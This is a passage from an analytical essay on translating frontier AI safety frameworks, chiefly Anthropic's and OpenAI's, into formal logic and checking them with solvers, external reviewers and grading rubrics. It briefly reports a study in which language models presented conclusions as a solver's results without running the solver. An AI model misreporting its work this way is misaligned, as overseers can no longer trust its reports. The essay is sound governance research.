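Anthropic's clause on notifying the Board, (S ∧ R) → B, shows how a mistake can survive the whole round trip. Suppose a model drops R, the finding that a substantiated report involves a material safety risk:

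- First formula: S → B
- Back-translation: "If Anthropic finds a report substantiated, it promptly notifies the Board."
- Second formula: S → B

The two formulas match, but both are wrong because they omit R, the condition that the report involves a material safety risk. Comparing either one with an independent encoding that kept R would expose the mistake. The solver would return S ∧ ¬R ∧ ¬B, which the faulty formula forbids and the correct one allows. In this case, a report is substantiated but involves no material safety risk, and Anthropic does not take it to the Board.

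Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. It flagged a serious change in meaning for 16% of the rules whose formulas matched and 29% of the others. A match is therefore some evidence that the translation is faithful, though this model is unreliable on legal text.

Every method of repair failed on twenty-six rules. These rules involved missing predicates, nested combinations of "and" and "or", exceptions, or numerical limits that depend on another condition. Frontier safety frameworks contain similar features, such as Google's footnote on low-risk deployments.

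A person can also compare the back-translation with the source, but only if the back-translation is exact. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) found in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* that language models explain cloud access policies fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. Their tool works out which requests a policy allows, then uses a language model only to simplify the description. With it, people's accuracy on the hardest part of a test about policy changes rose from 39% to 93%. Amazon avoids the problem by generating English versions of rules from fixed templates.

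### Results on statutes, contracts and tax forms

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compared how nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, encoded ten provisions of EU law. Each model encoded each provision once. Claude then matched the concepts across encodings, and a solver listed the cases in which two encodings gave different results.

The nine encodings of each provision form 36 pairs, for 360 pairs in all. Vernie and Grabmair set aside 56 pairs that shared too few concepts for a useful comparison. Of the remaining 304, about half were equivalent, and the rest disagreed in at least one case. Pairs that shared more concepts did not disagree in fewer cases, so two encodings can look alike and still give different results. Agreement was probably lower because the models were given only the text of each article, without the definitions and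 official guidance that a lawyer would consult.

Many disagreements may come from how finely an encoder divides a concept, such as whether "research or study" is treated as one concept or two. Vernie and Grabmair note that *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), which covers the EU's data protection law, attributes most failures to such choices rather than to faulty logic.

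Unstated assumptions also cause disagreement. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied whether clauses in real confidentiality agreements strictly imply certain statements. One clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This doesn't strictly imply that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. Two human annotators agreed in 81% of cases, and most of their disagreements were about whether a clause implied a statement or left it open.

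Wang and colleagues then had five language models translate the clauses into logic for a solver. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations, the solver's answers were right 74.5% of the time. The other four models scored between 42% and 60%, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%. When Claude classified the statements from its own formulas without a solver, its accuracy rose to 83%. But all five models sometimes presented a conclusion as the solver's result without running it, and they often relied on assumptions that were not in the clause. The solver is more useful for checking a policy despite its lower score, because a result of "does not follow" can reveal an assumption that the drafter needs to write down.

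The newest test produced the best results, but on text unusually well suited to the method. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models turn American tax forms and their instructions into programs, with one function for each computed cell. They corrected the programs using one set of completed returns, then tested them on returns that accountants had prepared separately.

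| Model | Cells right, first translation | Returns right, first translation | Returns right, after general debugging | Returns right, after cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 99.3% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.9% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.8% | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

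GPT-6 got 95% of the returns right with its first translation, compared with 17.5% for GPT-5.5, so earlier studies may soon understate what models can do. In the same table, Fable 5.1's first translation computed 94% of cells correctly but only 55% of returns, because errors carry into later cells that depend on earlier ones. A safety framework has similar dependencies, so a mistake in the definition of "highly capable" would affect every duty that uses the term.

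Han and colleagues chose forms partly because they need much less interpretation than statutes. The researchers also had an answer key for each cell, and the models scored much higher once they could use it. Safety frameworks have no such key. The nearest substitute is a record of past decisions, such as OpenAI's decision on how to treat GPT-5.3-Codex, but people dispute whether that decision was right.

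Other high scores depend on removing difficult text. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that compares several translations into temporal logic. Its developers found ambiguities and inconsistencies in existing test sets and discarded 48% of the examples. The system scored 96.4% and 100% on the two most strictly filtered sets. Someone encoding a company's policy cannot discard its ambiguous passages, which may contain the most important findings.

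No study appears to have measured how closely people or models agree when they encode a frontier safety framework.

### Telling an error from an ambiguity

Disagreement between encoders makes formal checking less convincing. If two teams encode the same policy and only one finds a conflict, the company can blame the translation. Someone also has to examine each difference, and many will be mistakes. Adopting the most common encoding would save time, but it can discard a reading that matters. For example, if seven of nine encoders took OpenAI's High cyber row to require safeguards whether or not a model has long-range autonomy, a majority vote would discard the reading OpenAI later relied on. When its translations disagree, Amazon's service instead returns two of them with a case where they give different results.

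*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) treats wrong translations and ambiguous sentences as separate challenges. Translating "x is positive" as x < 0 is wrong on any reading, whereas an ambiguous sentence has more than one faithful translation. A solver cannot tell these situations apart, since it finds a difference between two formulas in both. Asking the encoders to defend their results from the text can separate them:

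1. Have the solver find a case in which the encodings give different results.
2. Describe the case in ordinary words, and check the description against the solver's output.
3. Ask each encoder what the policy requires in that case, before revealing what their formula gives.
4. Ask each encoder to quote the words that support the answer.
5. Have a third reader, who does not know who wrote which formula, judge whether the quoted words support both answers.

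| What happens | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An encoder's answer differs from their own formula's | Translation error | Correct the formula |
| An encoder stands by the formula but can quote nothing in its support | Unstated assumption or misreading | Remove the assumption, or record it as a background fact |
| Both encoders quote words that support their answers, and the rest of the document settles nothing | Ambiguity | Keep both encodings and ask the company |
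| The encoders agree on the rule but not on whether the case meets one of its terms | Vagueness | Leave the term as a judgment predicate |

Amazon's airline study contains an example of the first row. The airline's policy refuses refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline denied boarding. The model encoded both passages as strict rules, which together granted and refused a refund to anyone denied boarding. A person who read the whole policy would not defend that result. The policy also contains a real ambiguity, because it offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but does not make clear whether passengers who still travelled can claim one.

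Vernie and Grabmair found both kinds of disagreement in EU law. One example comes from consumer law, under which a clause can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. Let D mean "the business drafted the clause in advance" and U "the business cannot prove that the parties negotiated it". Kimi K2.5's encoding treated a clause as not negotiated only if D ∧ U, while two other encodings used D ∨ U. The results differ if a gym manager improvises a clause while a customer is signing up and later cannot prove that they negotiated it, because D is false and U is true. Vernie and Grabmair judge Kimi's version wrong because the rule about proof protects the consumer and does not add a second condition.

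The other case concerns Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans AI systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race. An exception covers the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data and also mentions law enforcement. In simplified form, let C mean "the system infers race from biometric data", F "it labels or filters such data", P "it categorises such data for law enforcement" and W "the data are lawfully acquired". Four models' encodings treated law enforcement as a separate exception, and four others also required lawfully acquired data:

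Separate exception: banned ↔ C ∧ ¬((F ∧ W) ∨ P)

Lawful data always required: banned ↔ C ∧ ¬((F ∨ P) ∧ W)

The formulas differ only when C ∧ P ∧ ¬W is true, such as when police use such a system on unlawfully acquired data. Only the second formula bans this. The European Commission and civil-society groups also interpret the exception differently, so the difference between the formulas is good evidence of a real ambiguity in the text.

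Asking the encoder to defend its reading works less well when the encoder is a language model, because a model can write a plausible argument for almost any reading. Someone should check every quotation against the document and also ask the model to argue for the opposite reading. If it argues equally well for both, its arguments aren't evidence for either, and the third reader has to decide from the text.

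The procedure also works only when encodings disagree. In the gym example, Kimi K2.5 and another model, GLM-5.1, both assumed that "not negotiated" means "drafted in advance", although under the law advance drafting is only one way to reach that conclusion. Comparing their encodings could not reveal the mistake. Using models from different developers may make shared mistakes less likely, and a lawyer who encodes the text before seeing any model's version provides a more independent check.

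## What a formal version leaves out

Even if several encoders agree on every formula and the company confirms their reading, the solver's answers still depend on which predicates count as true. The company that made the promise usually decides that.

### The company supplies the inputs

Anthropic's duty to obtain an external review shows how this works. Let H mean "the Risk Report covers a highly capable model", R "the report is significantly redacted" and T "the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review":

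review due ↔ (H ∧ R) ∨ T

H depends on Anthropic concluding that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and R depends on a judgment by its officers, its board or the Trust. Someone encoding the commitment can mark who controls each predicate and check whether Anthropic could avoid the duty regardless of what others do. It could do so only if T is false, by concluding that no model is highly capable. If T is true, the review may still be private and may cover only some sections of the report.

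The rule is also circular. An outside reviewer would be well placed to challenge Anthropic's conclusion about a model's capability, but unless the Trust steps in, outside review is mandatory only after Anthropic concludes that the model is highly capable.

In 2026, it became unclear whether Anthropic's models had crossed this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of AI progress "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which read the unredacted report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the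 researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated a day earlier. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

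The solver needs one value for H, and the policy supports two:

- **H is false.** A model is highly capable only if that particular model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not concluded that any existing model does. The next Risk Report might then need no mandatory review, even though the threshold has been met.
- **H is true.** One route to the threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, which no single model can achieve by itself. Once the pace meets the test, Anthropic's current models count as highly capable.

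Anthropic writes that the threshold "is intended to reflect our definition of highly capable models", and it lists external review among its plans for when the threshold is met. Both passages support the second reading. But that list is in the column that Anthropic describes as only an overview of commitments made elsewhere. The November determination may also mean that Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, in which case its promises to delay would depend on its evidence about competitors. According to Zinner, Anthropic is still "evaluating the implications".

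A true-or-false predicate also leaves out how uncertain the measurement is. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's later estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. That range extends well below and well above a doubling. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, based on the same evidence, that the threshold "has already been crossed".

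### Who interprets and amends the text

Anthropic's policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the officer would choose between the two values of H. An outsider who does not know which reading the officer will choose can rely on a duty only where every plausible reading imposes it. If two readings give the duties D₁ and D₂, the outsider can rely only on D₁ ∧ D₂. Here that excludes the mandatory review, because one reading does not require it.

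The officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions, proposes changes to the policy and receives reports of noncompliance. A similar overlap of roles caused the fault in the university example that Margrave analysed, where one person was both faculty and student. Anthropic has combined the officer's roles on purpose, but this lets one person settle what a clause means and then approve a deployment under that interpretation. As a check, staff can report a suspected breach to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and any report about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member.

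Companies can also change their policies. With its board's approval, Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy on the same day that version takes effect, so it could remove a duty the day before that duty would apply. A promise encoded as "always p" therefore means "p unless the company amends the policy".

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, makes the same point about earlier versions of the policy. Anthropic could always revise them, although they easily gave the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore the crossing, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act as if a model had crossed when it is technically below the threshold but obviously risky. He would prefer them to honour thresholds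 even in cases that seem not to count.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework and justify material changes, but lets the developer decide most of what the framework contains. A company could bind itself more firmly by promising to publish any change that weakens a duty 60 days before it takes effect. The drawback is that a mistaken rule would also stay in force for those 60 days.

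### Cases that the drafters did not imagine

Some uncertainty would remain even if an independent body did all the judging. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the "open texture" of rules. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but its wording leaves unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car.

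Hart gave two reasons why drafters can't settle every case in advance. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not fully decided what they want in the cases they have not foreseen. In his example, the people who ban vehicles from a park are thinking of peace and quiet. They don't have to weigh that quiet against a child's pleasure until a child arrives with a toy car.

A drafter can notice a vague word like "many" and replace it with a number. Open texture is different, because even a precise term can turn out to be open when the world changes. In Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, its drafters had defined doubling with a worked calculation, but in July 2026 they still had to decide how the test applied if progress stayed steady only because AI tools offset a slowdown. The November determination then raised the question of what follows when a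 company meets the threshold on the basis of an expectation, although no existing model has crossed it.

A solver can help with open texture by listing unusual scenarios, but it can only combine predicates already in the encoding. If no predicate distinguishes toy cars from real ones, no scenario will contain a toy car.

### Rules, standards and the missing judge

Hart thought every legal system has to balance fixed rules, which people can apply themselves, against open questions that officials settle once a case arises. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two approaches in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). In his terms, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides much of what is required afterwards.

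A rule costs more to write, because someone has to work out the details in advance. A standard costs more to use, because people must predict what a court will say and the court must then work out the details of each case. Invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 to apply. Over n cases they cost the same when:

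100 + n = 10 + 10n

This gives n = 10, so the rule is cheaper than the standard only when there are more than ten cases. Kaplow's argument therefore supports using rules for conduct that recurs in much the same form, such as publishing a periodic report, and standards for rare events that differ from one another, such as a model's first crossing of a dangerous threshold.

Anthropic's experience supports that division. It now considers lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid", and it had already loosened its testing rules in October 2024. Until then, its policy called for testers to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and for tests to leave a safety margin equal to sixfold scaling. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required margin, and that its techniques could not predict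 such margins with confidence.

Kaplow's comparison assumes, however, that a court or agency will eventually say what the standard required. Anthropic promises "a strong argument" for safety, but its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" of whether its risk assessment is adequate. Without an outside judge, the company decides what the standard requires both before and after it acts. That judge would also have to rule before release, because a ruling after a catastrophe would come too late.

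Anthropic accepts much of this. It says its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. Until governments set that up, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do the job voluntarily.

METR has already done some of this work. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The policy requires a mandatory reviewer to address such disagreements but does not require Anthropic to change its decision in response. The public may also be unable to follow the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration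 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and to share its main conclusions about risk.

Outside judges are useful because the company no longer decides alone whether it has kept its promise. They still have to use judgment, as the differing views about Anthropic's threshold show.

### Checking part of a promise and returning the rest

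The best formal way to handle judgment predicates is to leave them open. Garg, Jia and Datta developed a method for this in *Policy Auditing over Incomplete Logs* (2011). Their algorithm, reduce, compares a policy with a record of what an organisation did. Each statement can be true, false or unknown. The algorithm checks as much of the policy as the record allows and returns the rest as a shorter policy. The algorithm runs again when someone adds information.

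One formal logic can express all 84 disclosure clauses in HIPAA's privacy rule, and the program that uses it has been tested on simulated hospital records. Medical privacy suits the method because its rules mix conditions that can be looked up in a database with conditions that depend on a doctor's beliefs or on future events.

Anthropic's external-review clause has the same mixture. The following record is invented, and the encoding leaves out some of the requirements for reviewers:

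| Condition | What the record contains | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic concluded that the report covers a highly capable model | A signed finding | true |
| The officer, chief executive or board judged the report significantly redacted | Three signed findings that it is not | false |
| The Trust judged the report significantly redacted (t) | Nothing | unknown |
| The Trust approved the reviewer | Minutes of a meeting | true |
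| The reviewer received the report within a week of the board and Trust | Emails sent five days apart | true |
| Anthropic asked for public comments within 30 days | A dated letter | true |
| The reviewer has no financial interest in Anthropic | A signed declaration | true |
| The reviewer has incentives to be candid (c) | Nothing that a computer can assess | unknown |

The first three rows make up the trigger and the other five make up the duty. Substituting the known values gives:

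(true ∧ (false ∨ t)) → (true ∧ true ∧ true ∧ true ∧ c)

The formula reduces to t → c, which leaves two of the eight conditions for people to judge. Someone must first ask the Trust whether it considers the report significantly redacted. If it does, someone must then assess whether the reviewer has enough reason to be candid. Otherwise, this part of the policy requires nothing more.

A program that treated missing information as false would have set t to false and reported full compliance. Garg, Jia and Datta's method avoids that mistake, but the "true" in the first row is still only Anthropic's conclusion. The output would be more useful if it also named who was responsible for each answer, so readers could see which came from the company.

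Anthropic already makes a similar division in a review it commissions from a third party about once a year. The review assesses whether the company followed its policy's main procedures, and covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A program could do some of this work from dated records, which would leave the reviewer more time for questions that need judgment.

### A policy that passes every check

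Even with every predicate settled, a policy can be free of logical faults and still allow a company to do something dangerous. Consider two rules:

1. If a model meets the danger threshold, the company will publish a report on its dangers and then release it.
2. If a model does not meet the danger threshold, the company will release it.

If D stands for "the model meets the danger threshold", the triggers are D and ¬D. Exactly one of them is true in every scenario, so the rules have no gap and cannot conflict. Both triggers are reachable, and each rule has only one plausible reading. But under these rules the company must release every model it builds, including one that could help someone start a pandemic.

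To find this fault, someone has to state what the policy is supposed to achieve. One possible requirement is that the company never releases a model above the threshold without adequate safeguards. With S for "the safeguards are adequate", the query is:

D ∧ ¬S ∧ release

The solver returns a dangerous, poorly protected model that Rule 1 still requires the company to release. Adding S as a condition of Rule 1 would fix the formal policy, but people would still have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

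Counting logical faults is a poor way to rank frameworks, because a company can remove every conflict by promising very little. The toy policy at the start has both a gap and a conflict, but it is safer than a framework like that because it requires the company to withhold every model above the danger threshold.

### What other methods find

Researchers have proposed several ways to judge frameworks without formal logic. Most of them examine whether the promises are worth having.

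*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. For each company on each criterion, the study gives a score, supporting quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from lacking practices that at least one competitor had already adopted.

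This method finds missing content. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and a solver would never detect that omission. The method also checks for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" at important decisions. But Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and their scores describe the policies of 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated risk officer, while the median company scored zero, but that officer's power to interpret the policy is a concern because it affects who controls the inputs.

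*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. Graders could use surveys, rounds of scoring and discussion, or audits with access to confidential material. Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete. One is whether clear causal pathways explain how the framework would keep risks acceptable, and whether those pathways are logically consistent and rest on reasonable assumptions. A solver could help check consistency, but a grader would have to judge the assumptions. Alaga and colleagues concede that many criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to distinguish the six grades, and that the rubric weights all criteria equally. The grades in their paper are samples for imaginary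 frameworks.

Coggins and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's Preparedness Framework using affordance analysis, which examines what a thing makes easy or hard for people to do. They sorted the framework's provisions by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. They found that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of the risks in an MIT catalogue, and that it allows OpenAI's chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities. Their paper's title states that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". The categories "encourage" and "discourage" are useful because deontic logic has no standard operator for either. When Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover, an affordance analyst can record encouragement, but a formula records only that pausing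 is permitted.

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described the "LeCun test" for safety policies in *The Checklist* (2024), naming it after the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of catastrophic AI risk. Imagine that another developer adopts the policy as binding, but the person in charge of carrying it out thinks worries about catastrophic AI are mostly nonsense. A good policy should still make the developer behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious to others.

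A solver can run a version of this test. The encoder sets every judgment predicate the company controls to the value a sceptic would choose, and the solver computes which duties remain. Under Anthropic's current policy, a sceptical company would conclude that no model is highly capable, so neither duty to delay would take effect. The company would still have to publish Risk Reports, disclose each redaction, give the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, brief the Trust and commission the annual procedural review. The policy fails the first half of the test but does better on the second, because many people could see what the company was doing.

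The two-rule policy shows how the methods differ:

| Method | What it would find in the two-rule policy |
|---|---|
| Formal checks for gaps, conflicts and unreachable triggers | No fault |
| Formal check against a stated safety requirement | A dangerous model that the company must release without adequate safeguards |
| Stelling and colleagues' criteria | No safeguards, no limit on acceptable risk and nobody in charge |
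| Alaga and colleagues' rubric | No credible path from publishing a report to reducing the risk |
| Affordance analysis | The policy demands every release and refuses none |
| LeCun test | A sceptic would decide that no model is dangerous and never publish a report |

Only the formal checks can prove that a given kind of fault is absent, but the other methods are better at finding faults that nobody has defined in advance. Graders can also disagree about scores, while solvers cannot return conflicting answers for the same formula. A critic who wants to publish a result that a company cannot dismiss as opinion therefore has a reason to use both kinds of method.

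### The price of precision

Formalizing a policy could make it worse, most obviously by creating false confidence. Readers could easily mistake "a solver proved that the policy has no gaps" for "the policy is safe", and the first statement would be true of the two-rule policy. A company could reduce this danger by publishing, with the result, the properties it checked and the predicates it left to its own judgment.

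Precise drafting can also reward literal compliance. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were improving how they drew out the models' abilities. Anthropic says the evaluations were better as a result. A formula with a three-month deadline would mark the late round as a breach and a rushed round as compliance. Precise promises also make breaches easier to prove, so when breaches carry legal penalties, a cautious legal department might respond to a demand for precision by promising less. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework under SB 53.

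A drafter may also want to leave a question open. A drafter who had to turn Anthropic's statement about considering a pause into a clean rule would have to either write a firm duty to pause, which Anthropic has rejected, or say nothing, which would tell readers less about Anthropic's intentions.

Some of this flexibility can survive if the drafter controls how judgment enters the formula. Let F stand for a condition that outsiders can observe, and J for the company's judgment that a model is dangerous. There are two ways to combine them:

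duty ↔ (F ∧ J)

duty ↔ (F ∨ J)

If the rule joins F and the company's judgment with "and", the company can escape the duty by judging the model harmless. If it joins them with "or", F is enough to trigger the duty, and the company's judgment can only add cases. The "or" version lets the company respond to unforeseen dangers without letting it explain away expected ones. It will sometimes impose the duty on a harmless model, so it works best for duties that take little effort, such as writing a report.

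Anthropic moved in this direction when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier version of its policy required it to prepare a case about the risks of misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automated research. Anthropic found that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, whether or not it had crossed the threshold. Someone still has to judge what "clearly" means, but outsiders can compare two released models much more easily than they can measure how far AI has sped up Anthropic's research.
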